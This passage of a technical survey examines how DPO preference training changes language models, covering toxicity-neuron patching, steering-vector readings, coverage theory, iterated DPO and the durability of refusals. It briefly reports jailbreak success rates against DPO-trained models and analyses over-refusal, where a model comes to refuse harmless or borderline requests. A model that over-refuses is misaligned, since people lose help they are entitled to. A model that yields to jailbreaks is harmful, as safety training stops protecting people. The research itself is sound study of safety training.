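The four groups together reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221, which would not change the overall result.

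This result is less surprising than it looks, because the four groups include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is over half the neurons in the model. Patching them copies the changes that reduced toxicity and omits the ones that increased it, so it can easily reduce toxicity more than DPO does. Patching the omitted neurons made all four models more toxic. The direction of each group's change also follows mostly from arithmetic, since a neuron that points towards toxicity contributes less only if its activation falls.

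Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its value vector aligned with the probe, and they describe the changes as largely random. The four groups are therefore better understood as a way to add up a diffuse effect than as four separate mechanisms. But the patching convincingly shows that no small set of toxic neurons accounts for what DPO does.

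### Reducing toxicity without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without DPO. They selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% of its size, lowering it if the value vector pointed towards toxicity and raising it if the vector pointed away. These edits matched DPO's toxicity score on Llama and improved on it for the other three models.

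The method doesn't need a trained probe. It can instead use the average embedding of five swear words minus the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With 60% of neurons edited, this version reached lower toxicity than DPO on Gemma and Mistral and came close to DPO on the other two models.

After editing, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the real text. Llama's F1 score for this overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. But editing barely changed Llama's perplexity, while DPO roughly doubled it.

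Many tiny changes along one direction are thus enough to make a model much less toxic. This doesn't prove DPO works the same way, since two different interventions can produce the same score, but it does make DPO's small weight changes less puzzling.

According to both papers, DPO barely moves the weights, the vectors promoting toxic words survive, and many small changes produce the effect. The papers differ on how these changes reduce toxicity. In the earlier account, the changes mainly keep the residual stream from activating a few toxic neurons. In the later one, most of the reduction comes from neurons with no obvious connection to toxic words. The key-scaling experiment fits both accounts, because reactivating a few neurons can be enough to restore toxicity even if quieting them contributed little to the original reduction.

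### DPO as a push in one direction

If DPO mostly shifts activations, the shift might be nearly the same for every prompt. DPO would then do roughly what a steering vector does, which is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations as it generates text, for example to make the text more polite.

The argument for this starts from an identity that Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, derive step by step and credit to Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*. Take a single next token, with y_w as the preferred token and y_l as the rejected one. A token's log-probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every token, so that term cancels in the difference:

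$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

Here h(x) is the hidden embedding and e_w and e_l are the two tokens' unembeddings. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to h(x) therefore lies along e_w − e_l, as in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". This direction is the same for every prompt with the same two answers.

Jafari and colleagues note that, for whole responses, the identity holds exactly only at the position where the two texts first differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the hidden embeddings differ too. Each pair of tokens also has its own direction, so the algebra doesn't imply a direction common to all pairs, and showing that one exists requires an approximation or evidence.

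Refusal data may be closer to the ideal case than general chat data. Many refusals open with "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and many compliant answers open with "Sure" or "Here", so the tokens where the two responses diverge would often be similar from one preference pair to the next.

Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on general chat comparisons, with β = 1 and the token embeddings fixed, and looked for a common direction in how its hidden states changed. On held-out prompts, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the DPO model's and averaged the differences. The differences for individual prompts were nearly parallel to this average, with cosine similarities mostly in the high 0.9s. When they subtracted the average from the DPO model's hidden states, it behaved almost like the original. Adding a preference vector to the original model made its answers better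 aligned and less toxic up to a point, after which they drifted from what the prompt asked for.

They treat the subtraction as a causal test, but it adds little to the first finding. If the final hidden state after DPO is close to the original state plus a constant vector, subtracting that vector must give something close to the original state. Both models compute token scores from the final state in the same way, so the original behaviour has to return. The last layer also can't show what happened in earlier ones. A model could handle harmful requests quite differently in its middle layers and still end up with a similar shift in the last layer.

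The evidence from Raina and colleagues supports the claim that, for one model and one kind of data, most of the change DPO makes in the final layer points in the same direction. They conclude more broadly that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held aligned values, without believing in them, but their experiment doesn't measure belief.

### What a constant push could do to refusals

A constant push might seem too crude to explain a model that refuses the virus request and still answers questions about soup. In fact it could produce this behaviour, provided the original model already responds to the two requests differently. Suppose the first word decides whether the model refuses, and DPO adds the same vector to the final hidden state on every prompt. The log-odds of refusal then rise by the same amount everywhere, for example by 6 nats:

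| Request | Log-odds of refusal before | Refusal rate before | Log-odds after | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a computer virus | −4 | 1.8% | 2 | 88% |
| Explain how computer viruses spread | −7 | 0.1% | −1 | 27% |
| Give a soup recipe | −12 | Almost 0% | −6 | 0.2% |

The model now refuses the harmful request most of the time and the soup recipe almost never, although training has added nothing that distinguishes one request from another. It relies on a distinction the original model already made, but too weakly to affect its answers. It refuses the harmless virus question too often because the original model treated that question somewhat like the harmful one. If the original model had given all three requests the same odds of refusal, applying the same push toward refusal to each could not have separated them.

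This simplified example shows how DPO could raise the refusal rate without teaching the model anything new about harm. If DPO works this way, the harmless prompts a model refuses afterward should be the ones it was already most inclined to refuse. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's refusal probabilities on the same prompts before and after DPO.

Some evidence suggests that a preference loss can change a model's behaviour through a single vector. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) uses preference optimization to learn a steering vector and reports that the vector controls behaviour effectively. But DPO can normally adjust the whole network, so it may not find the same solution.

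In their own method, by contrast, Jafari and colleagues trained small adapters on a model's attention blocks with the standard DPO loss, using preference pairs for a wide range of concepts. The changes in activations varied with the context, and how closely they matched a simple steering direction depended on the concept. The data were deliberately varied, and a poor match with one direction doesn't rule out a match with another. Still, the result fits the algebra, in which the DPO loss alone doesn't force a single direction.

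It is also important not to read too much into the fact that DPO changes activations, because any fine-tuning does. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the effect of an update on one linear layer as

$$\Delta h = \Delta W\, h + \Delta b$$

where h is the layer's input, W its weights and b its bias, a constant vector it adds. A steering vector is the special case in which only b changes, so the shift is the same for every input. A change to the weights normally gives a shift that depends on the input. Whether DPO resembles steering is thus a question about how much ΔW h varies between prompts in practice.

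Researchers also disagree about where in the network the change occurs. Raina and colleagues place it in the last few layers. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity generally grew towards the end, though they caution that this may be partly because they took the probe from the last layer. *Alignment may be localized*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when layers were moved between a base model and a preference-tuned one, the effect was mostly around the middle. It also reports that a compact approximation of the change kept nearly all of the effect. This result is compatible with a change spread over many neurons, since thousands of neurons can each push slightly in the same direction.

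### A change that applies only to unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give a different account. They compared DPO with SFT on safe responses and with unlearning, which adds a penalty for producing the unsafe response. They trained small transformers on an artificial language to have full control over which requests were unsafe.

Each input in this language combines a task with something to perform it on, because whether a request is unsafe depends on both parts. For example, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but harmful with "bomb", and "bomb" is harmless in a question about history. The model first learned to carry out all the tasks. In safety training, it learned to give a special null output, which stands in for refusal, when the combination was unsafe, and to carry out the task as usual otherwise.

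All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs into the weights' null space. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero, so inputs in the null space have no effect on the matrix's output. For example, a matrix that keeps the first coordinate of a vector and deletes the second turns (0, 3) into (0, 0). The changes acted mainly on unsafe inputs, and the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

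Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and the model then processed them as if they were safe. This implies that the model could still carry out the unsafe task and that the new transformation had not taken effect.

The findings of Jain and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a constant push, because a shift that mostly leaves benign inputs alone is not the same on every prompt. Raina and colleagues nonetheless cite the work in support of their view, describing it as a small filter that leaves benign inputs almost unchanged. Differences in the training data may explain the conflict. General chat comparisons reward a similar style on every prompt, so a constant shift can satisfy many of them. Jain and colleagues trained their models to refuse unsafe inputs and answer safe ones, which rewards a change that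 depends on the input.

A safety dataset made only of harmful prompts might then produce something closer to a constant push, while adding harmless prompts with helpful chosen answers might make the change more selective. That would fit the earlier argument that such pairs reduce over-refusal. None of the experiments described here varied the mix of prompts and examined the activations, so this is a guess.

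The artificial setting makes selective change easier to learn and detect because every refusal is the same null output and each input is clearly safe or unsafe. Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in ordinary English. But they compared each pretrained model with its chat version, so the differences they measured come from all of chat training, and DPO was at most one part of that.

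### How far the evidence reaches

The small change in the weights is weaker evidence that DPO leaves harmful abilities in place than it is often taken to be, because a network can behave quite differently even when each of its parts looks almost the same. Two vectors of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can differ by 14% of that length, and small differences accumulate over many layers. After DPO, Llama's value vectors had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 7 to about 15.

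Restoring the behaviour is better evidence than finding similar weights, because it shows that the ability was still present. Lee and colleagues restored toxic language in one small model. Yang and colleagues suggest that small disruptions anywhere in a model might reactivate harmful behaviour, but they didn't test that.

Reducing toxic language in a pretrained model also differs from teaching a chat model to refuse. A toxic continuation usually contains recognisable words, and single value vectors can promote those words. Instructions for a computer virus can contain no offensive words at all, and the knowledge behind them is probably spread over many parts of the network. None of these experiments identified that knowledge. Toxicity can also be reduced on all prompts without harm, since few prompts call for insults, whereas a useful chat model must refuse some requests and answer others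 that resemble them.

A single probe may not fully capture toxicity. When Yang and colleagues replaced the GPT-2 probe with three directions, each for a different kind of toxic language, about three-quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another, so the neurons could no longer be sorted into groups. Harmful requests cover an even wider range, from fraud to weapons, so a single direction for harm could be just as incomplete.

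These findings also don't show that DPO is shallower than other methods, because neither toxicity study trained a model with SFT or reinforcement learning on the same data for comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and scattered, but Jain and colleagues found that SFT without such a penalty also made only small changes to the MLP weights. Xu and colleagues trained weight updates and steering vectors with SFT and with a preference objective other than DPO, and got similar curves when they varied the strength of each intervention.

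Even with these gaps, the toxicity experiments make it harder to assume that a model has lost a behaviour just because the behaviour has become rare. A more direct test for refusals would compare a chat model immediately before and after a DPO stage that greatly increased its refusal rate. Researchers could patch activations from one version into the other on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, then repeat the test with a copy trained only with SFT on the same chosen refusals. If DPO had taught the model a new distinction, the patches that restored compliance should differ between the two kinds of request.

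## When DPO can produce behaviour the starting model rarely shows

DPO's ideal policy only reweights the reference model's responses, which seems to rule out new behaviour. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large its reward, so perfect training could only redistribute probability among responses the starting model could already give.

The reasoning is correct, but a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose all refusals of the virus request together have a probability of one in 100 million. If DPO raises the log-odds of refusal by 20 nats, the odds grow by a factor of about 485 million and the model refuses 83% of the time. A shift of that size isn't extreme, since the ideal gain at β = 0.1 with 90% agreement among raters was 22 nats. DPO could in principle turn a behaviour that no tester would have seen into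 the model's usual one.

### What counts as new

If a model used to refuse once in 100 million attempts and now refuses most of the time, training has made a rare response common. This differs from learning a rule, which lets the model generalise to requests outside its training data. For example, a model trained only on pairs about computer viruses might also refuse to help with nerve gas. Both differ from gaining an ability, such as writing working code when the model couldn't before training.

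A positive probability is very weak evidence of ability. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives every token about the same probability, so any particular 200-token program has a log-probability near −2,164 nats, yet the model can't program. Even raising the probability of one correct program enough for the model to produce it often would not give the right program for the next request.

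Most of the experiments below concern rare responses, and a few concern generalisation. None tests whether DPO can add a new ability. The Hausa models described in the background suggest that DPO is poor at this, because after DPO they reliably refused harmful requests, but mostly in low-quality Hausa.

### What fixed pairs cover

The DPO loss contains information only about the responses in its pairs and whatever the network treats as similar to them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this limit through coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses that a policy might give. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies

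$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy under consideration, every prompt and every response. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of C√ε.

For a language model, C exists but is enormous. If a policy always gives one particular 200-token answer, and the reference model assigns that answer a probability of 10⁻³¹, then C must be at least 10³¹, which makes the guarantee useless.

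Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose the reference model always gives either a refusal or the virus instructions, never a third response such as gibberish. Suppose also that DPO learns the difference between the two implicit rewards perfectly but makes both rewards too low by 0.05. At β = 0.1, each response has 61% of the probability it should have, because e^{−0.05/0.1} ≈ 0.61. The remaining 39% of the total probability has to go to gibberish. The loss doesn't change, since it depends only on the difference between the rewards, but the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

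A response with zero probability under the starting model also has zero probability under the ideal policy, but some other policies with an equally low DPO loss give it positive probability. DPO can therefore introduce responses that the starting model never gave, though nothing in the loss makes them good. The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. In a real model, the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

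RLHF needs a weaker coverage condition than DPO because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to write gibberish, the KL term penalises it. When the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β, so the data only need to cover policies within that distance. This guarantee fails if the reward model can give an unseen response an unlimited score. Even when it holds, a policy with a modest KL divergence can make some responses vastly more likely than the reference model does.

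To get part of this benefit with less computation, Song and colleagues add a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimate it on fresh samples from the policy. They call the method hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which is unrelated to the HyPO of Yuan and colleagues. In summarisation with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO had a GPT-4 win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and diverged from the reference model by 49 nats instead of 69. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

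The hybrid method still did worse than PPO at summarisation. Its fresh samples have no labels, so they can't be used to tell which new responses are better. They only keep the policy from drifting, which helps prevent gibberish but would also slow training meant to make rare refusals more common.

### Responses that appear in no pair

A policy can also move in a good direction beyond its data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features each. Here is the same example applied to the virus request, with training pairs that compare only the instructions with a vague answer and always prefer the vague answer:

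| Response | Features | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Vague answer | (½, ½) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Refusal | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The policy scores each response by multiplying its features by two weights and adding the products. Both weights start at 1. DPO moves them along the features of the vague answer minus those of the instructions, which is (−½, ½). When the weights reach (0, 2), the refusal has two-thirds of the probability, although no pair contained a refusal. The chosen response has become less likely, and here that is an improvement. (The rewards printed in the paper make the unseen response the worst of the three, which contradicts its conclusion, so the two reward weights are probably in the wrong order.)

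A larger simulation had 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons among only half of them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that data about one response gave no information about another. DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but no longer had any information about which of them were good.

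Preference pairs can therefore teach something general if the model's representations of the responses extend correctly to new cases. Generalisation can also go wrong, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. A developer who trains a model to prefer cautious answers over reckless ones might get more refusals even if none of the training pairs contain one, but would have to sample from the model to find out.

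### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested how well training methods work when the best responses are rare under the starting model. In its clearest experiments, the reward was based on response length, which made the true reward easy to measure. In one setting, shorter was always better, so the starting model seldom wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the average in the dataset. A third setting also favoured short responses, but truncated 95% of the responses in the data, which made the data unlike the model's own output.

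In a comparison with SFT on the chosen responses alone, DPO shortened the model's answers much more when the best responses were rare, but the two methods did about equally well when the best length was already common. DPO's downward push on rejected responses is thus most useful when the model has to move away from its usual behaviour. This result counts against the view that DPO merely strengthens what a model usually does.

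But giving a short answer isn't a new skill, because any model can stop early. These experiments show that DPO can make rare responses common, but they don't show whether it can give a model new abilities.

Tajwar and colleagues then varied how often the policy supplied new responses for training. With PPO, more frequent sampling improved results in both settings that favoured short answers and made little difference when the best length was average. It also helped two other methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A reward model trained on the original pairs labelled the new responses, so the improvement didn't require new human judgements.

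DPO can also train on fresh samples. For each prompt, the current policy generates several responses and a reward model ranks them. A higher-ranked response is then paired with a lower-ranked one, with the higher-ranked response as the chosen one. In the length experiments that favoured short answers, this on-policy version learned faster and ended with better results than offline DPO, PPO and SFT on fresh samples. Some of offline DPO's apparent limits therefore come from training on a fixed set of pairs rather than from the DPO loss.

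Refusal may be harder to teach this way than brevity. A model that writes long answers will sometimes write a slightly shorter one, so every round of samples includes shorter answers to train on. If a model refuses one harmful request in 1,000 and a developer samples eight responses to each, fewer than 1% of the requests will produce a refusal to train on. Vague answers might serve as intermediate steps, but only if the judge ranks them above full compliance.

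Fixed preference pairs can contain refusals that the model would almost never generate, but these may differ too much from its own responses to change what it generates freely. Bilibili's chosen refusals fall between such refusals and the model's usual responses, because the model generated them, but only when instructed to refuse.

### Teaching the behaviour with SFT first

The simplest way to give DPO a better starting point is to run SFT on examples of the desired behaviour. In the example with one refusal in 100 million attempts, the log-odds of refusal are −18.4. If SFT raises the refusal rate to 5%, the log-odds become −2.9, and DPO needs about 3 more nats to reach an even chance. SFT would then account for about 15.5 of the 18.4 nats, even though the refusal rate rises by more percentage points during DPO. Fresh sampling also becomes practical, because about a third of prompts would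 produce at least one refusal in eight attempts.

The failed runs on the small Brazilian-Portuguese models took place before the project's safety SFT, which fits this account. They don't prove it, because nobody repeated them after the SFT with everything else unchanged.

SFT on chosen responses can also make the rejected ones more likely, as Tajwar and colleagues found in both a Pythia and a Mistral model. If the chosen response is a cautious outline of how viruses work and the rejected one is complete code, SFT on the outline might make the code more likely. The effect should be weaker when the chosen response is a short refusal, which has less in common with the code. The refusals in the SFT data need some variety, or the model may learn one stock phrase and apply it too widely.

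### Repeating DPO with new pairs

In iterated DPO, the trained policy generates new responses, people or a judge model compare them, and another round of training begins. How far the policy can move from the starting model over many rounds depends on whether the reference model is also updated between rounds.

Chen and colleagues, in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what such loops do in the long run. Their main model uses IPO and a reference that mixes the current policy with the original one. Let s be the current policy's share of this mixture, ℓ the log-odds of one response over another, and g the gain that the comparisons produce in one round. The update is

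$$\ell_{t+1} = s\,\ell_t + (1-s)\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + g$$

If g stays the same from round to round, the total gain approaches g/(1 − s). In the worked pair, the refusal starts 10 nats behind the instructions. With unanimous raters, fixed comparison data and β = 0.1, IPO's gain is 5 nats per round:

| Share of current policy in the reference | Total gain | Final position of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
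| 0 | 5 nats | 5 nats behind |
| 0.5 | 10 nats | Level |
| 0.8 | 25 nats | 15 nats ahead |
| 1 | No limit | Further ahead each round |

The reference share therefore matters as much as β for how far a model can move. If a developer keeps the original reference throughout, no number of training rounds on these comparisons will make the refusal more likely than the instructions.

The last row has no limit, which is also the main danger. When preferences have a strong, consistent order and the current policy fully replaces the reference, Chen and colleagues prove that nearly all the probability ends up on the top response. Starting from a more varied reference model doesn't prevent this. For the virus request, a collapse onto refusal would mostly be welcome. But for a borderline question about picking locks, 60% of raters might prefer a refusal. IPO at β = 0.1 would then raise the log-odds of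 refusal by 1 nat per round. Ten rounds would multiply the odds by about 22,000, so the model would almost always refuse even though raters only slightly preferred it.

Chen and colleagues checked this collapse, and the swings that cyclic preferences can cause, in simulations based on human ratings of four responses to each prompt. They ran 3,000 rounds on 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 cases with a consistent order. A larger share of the current policy in the reference, a weaker KL penalty, and more fresh sampling each increased the swings in the cyclic cases and the concentration in the ordered ones. The simulations did not use a language model, and few developers would run anything like 3,000 rounds, so the results are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in practice.

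Iteration also makes pairs of two refusals more common as the model becomes safer, which brings back the problem that Razin and colleagues found.

### Updating the reference during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces trust region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model during a single DPO run without collecting new preference pairs. The soft version mixes some of the policy's weights into the reference model at every training step, while the hard version replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals.

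If a hard update happens when the worked pair's log-probabilities are −28 for the refusal and −26 for the compliant answer, these become the reference values. The reward margin returns to zero, the gradient weight rises from 0.31 to 0.5, and the refusal trails by 2 nats in the reference instead of 10. When the refusal catches up, the reward margin is 0.2 and the weight is still 0.45, whereas without the update the weight would have fallen to 0.27. The update addresses the fading gradient that Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction, but it affects every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly.

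Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference model for a different reason. They suspected that once the chosen responses begin to lose probability, the flattening loss makes the fall hard to reverse, and that updating the reference would restart learning. In a toy problem with a single training pair, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair, while TR-DPO raised the probability of the chosen response.

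They then trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, starting from either their own SFT model or Meta's Instruct model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are corrected for answer length:

| Starting model and test | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own SFT model, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Own SFT model, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
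| Instruct model, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The improvement was large for the less developed starting model and small for the one that had already gone through Meta's chat training. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so some of the difference could come from how the two were implemented.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred Pythia 2.8B trained with soft-updated TR-DPO to the DPO version in 42.4% of 500 comparisons, preferred the DPO version in 32.4%, and judged the rest ties. With the same setting at 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO won 35.0% of comparisons and lost 40.6%. Lowering β in ordinary DPO on the smaller model didn't match TR-DPO. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, TR-DPO's answers scored higher on a combined measure of quality and harmlessness.

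Updating the reference model frequently can hurt performance. Replacing it every 64 steps made Pythia 2.8B lose to ordinary DPO by 29.6% to 51.0%, while replacing it every 512 steps worked well. For Llama, every 32 steps was best, and intervals shorter than 16 steps were unstable. The right interval evidently depends on the model and the data.

A moving reference also weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model. If training has started to reduce refusals, as in the SORRY-Bench experiment, each reference update makes the damaged policy the new standard of comparison. TR-DPO's better chat scores also didn't come with resistance to jailbreaks. With one automated jailbreak method, the best single template succeeded on 97% of harmful questions against ordinary DPO and 98–99% against TR-DPO. A second method succeeded against both every time.

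Changing the reference doesn't necessarily push a model towards rare behaviour. *Improving Data Utilization in Direct Preference Optimization Using a Guiding Reference Model* introduces Pre-DPO, which uses a guiding reference to give more weight to pairs that suit the model being trained, typically the easier ones. Pre-DPO improved length-controlled win rates by 2.5 points on average. But the rarest refusals would probably be among the harder pairs, so the model might learn them more slowly under this weighting.

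### Generalisation to unseen requests

DPO's effects on refusal extend beyond its training prompts. In the Suan experiments, models trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF became much safer on HarmBench, a separate benchmark, and memorised refusals to particular requests can't explain that improvement. Over-refusal is also evidence of generalisation, since the models learned to refuse harmless questions that were absent from the training pairs. The SORRY-Bench runs show unwanted generalisation, with the loss of refusals spreading to held-out harmful prompts.

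None of this establishes that DPO taught the models to recognise harm. Their pretraining data included a great deal about crime and danger, and before DPO they already gave no harmful answer to about 60% of HarmBench's requests on average. As the constant-push example showed, raising the odds of refusal on every prompt can make it look as if the model has learned a new rule, if the starting model was already more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

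The artificial-language experiment by Jain and colleagues is better evidence of a learned rule, because DPO taught their small models to refuse only unsafe combinations of task and object. A comparable test on a chat model would need a rule that the model has no tendency to follow, such as refusing any request that mentions one invented company. Training a persona would test this less decisively, because a pretrained model can already imitate many characters and DPO might only select one of them.

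### Comparisons with SFT and reinforcement learning

Direct comparisons on safety favour different methods for different goals. The Hausa study concluded that SFT taught the models how to refuse and DPO taught them when to refuse. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' results on length, where DPO was better at moving the model towards short answers it could already write.

Coverage may be one reason PPO's answers were more helpful than DPO's in the SafeRLHF comparison. PPO scores the policy's own responses throughout training, so a reward model that favours helpful answers can penalise unnecessary refusals as soon as they appear. Offline DPO has no such check. On Anthropic's data, iterated DPO ranked between ordinary DPO and PPO, which suggests that fresh samples explain some but not all of PPO's advantage.

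The Olmo 3 results make a general ranking even harder, because the model's safety score rose far more during later reinforcement learning on other tasks than during DPO. That later training may have brought out refusals the model had already learned during SFT.

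## How well trained refusals survive later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model again, perhaps on medical questions or computer code. How well its refusals survive helps show what safety training changed. If DPO mostly changed how the model opens its replies to harmful requests, a little training on ordinary answers should undo that change. The refusals should last longer if DPO changed how the model handles such requests.

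How well refusals survive later fine-tuning is an imperfect measure of how deeply safety training changed a model, because enough further training can overwrite any behaviour, and because durability also depends on how strongly the model favoured refusal to begin with. Suppose later training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 6 nats on every harmful request. A model that starts with log-odds of 5 goes from refusing 99.3% of the time to 27%, while one that starts at 10 goes from 99.995% to 98%. A benchmark with a few hundred prompts could hardly tell these models apart before the later training. A superficial change that strongly favours refusal might therefore outlast a deeper one that favours it less, even if both scored about the same at first.

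### Refusals that begin alike

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trace the problem to the wording of refusals. They gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted how often responses opened with the same five words. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses to harmless instructions and over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". They call this an outlier mode, meaning a narrow set of replies that barely depend on the request and to which the original model would assign a low probability.

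Training methods other than DPO can also produce uniform refusal openings. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of harmful test requests.

To study how a model learns a stock refusal, Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on a mixture of harmless and harmful instructions. They paired the harmful ones with one of three kinds of reply: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe answer written for that request. The model learned both fixed replies almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave them to unseen harmful prompts. Its overlap with the individually written answers stayed much lower, which was nearly unavoidable because no model could guess the exact wording of an answer it had never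 seen.

The two fixed replies are more informative. In both cases the model had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it did so just as fast when the reply was meaningless. It probably attached a new reply to a distinction it could already make. A linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in both the base model and the safety-trained versions, but the two sets of prompts came from different datasets, and the probe may have used differences between the datasets.

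They also measured how strongly each kind of reply affects the model at the start of training. The table gives the loss and the gradient norm for the output head (the matrix of token unembeddings) on four harmful prompts.

| Reply in training | Loss | Gradient length | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
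| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Answer written for the request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a typical token of a natural answer, so fitting the refusal takes a bigger change. The eightfold difference in gradient length probably exaggerates how much bigger, because the gradients from the same sentence on all four prompts add up, while those from four different answers partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement doesn't separate the effects of a response's length, its relevance to the request and its probability under the original model. The measurement also applies only to SFT, because they didn't repeat it with the DPO loss.

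### More natural refusals under SFT

Their remedy is Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST). In the SFT version, a chat model explains why a request is harmful and responds based on that explanation, and the base model trains on the result. Each base model in the next table trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more harmless ones. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated harmful on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

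| Base model | Fixed refusals: before, after further SFT | NEST: before, after further SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

The NEST models finished 16 to 19 points safer, but they also started safer. On Qwen, harmful responses rose slightly more with NEST than with fixed refusals, and on Mistral the two rises were close. Only Llama clearly lost safety more slowly with NEST. In a second test, training on grade-school mathematics also reduced Llama's refusal rate less with NEST (from 67.7% to 34.2%) than with fixed refusals (from 60.6% to 16.2%).

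### DPO pairs from the model's own safe answers

For DPO, NEST samples 50 responses to each prompt from the model that is about to train. A reward model scores each response's helpfulness, r, and a cost model scores its harm, c, which is negative for safe responses. Among the safe responses, the chosen one is

$$y_w = \arg\min_{y\ \text{safe}}\ r(x,y)\, c(x,y)$$

Suppose a curt refusal of the virus request scores r = 0.5 and c = −4, and a refusal that offers to explain antivirus software scores r = 2 and c = −3. The products are −2 and −6, so NEST chooses the second. The rejected response is the most harmful of the 50 or, if none is harmful, usually an unhelpful one. If none of the 50 is safe, NEST drops the prompt. This removed 34% of prompts for one model and about 11% for the other two. The requests a model handles worst may therefore never enter its safety training.

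Zhang and colleagues compared these pairs with the existing pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, then continued with SFT on Alpaca's harmless instructions. The table again gives the share of harmful responses on AdvBench:

| Model | Dataset pairs: after DPO, after further SFT | NEST pairs: after DPO, after further SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.06%, 75.4% | 0.19%, 71.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3%, 86.8% | 58.1%, 84.4% |
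| Vicuna 7B | 7.6%, 48.5% | 3.5%, 45.8% |

The most striking result is for Mistral, which gave about one harmful response in 1,560 attempts after ordinary DPO. After further training on harmless data, it gave harmful responses to three-quarters of the requests, so whatever margin DPO had given refusals over harmful responses was too small to survive that training.

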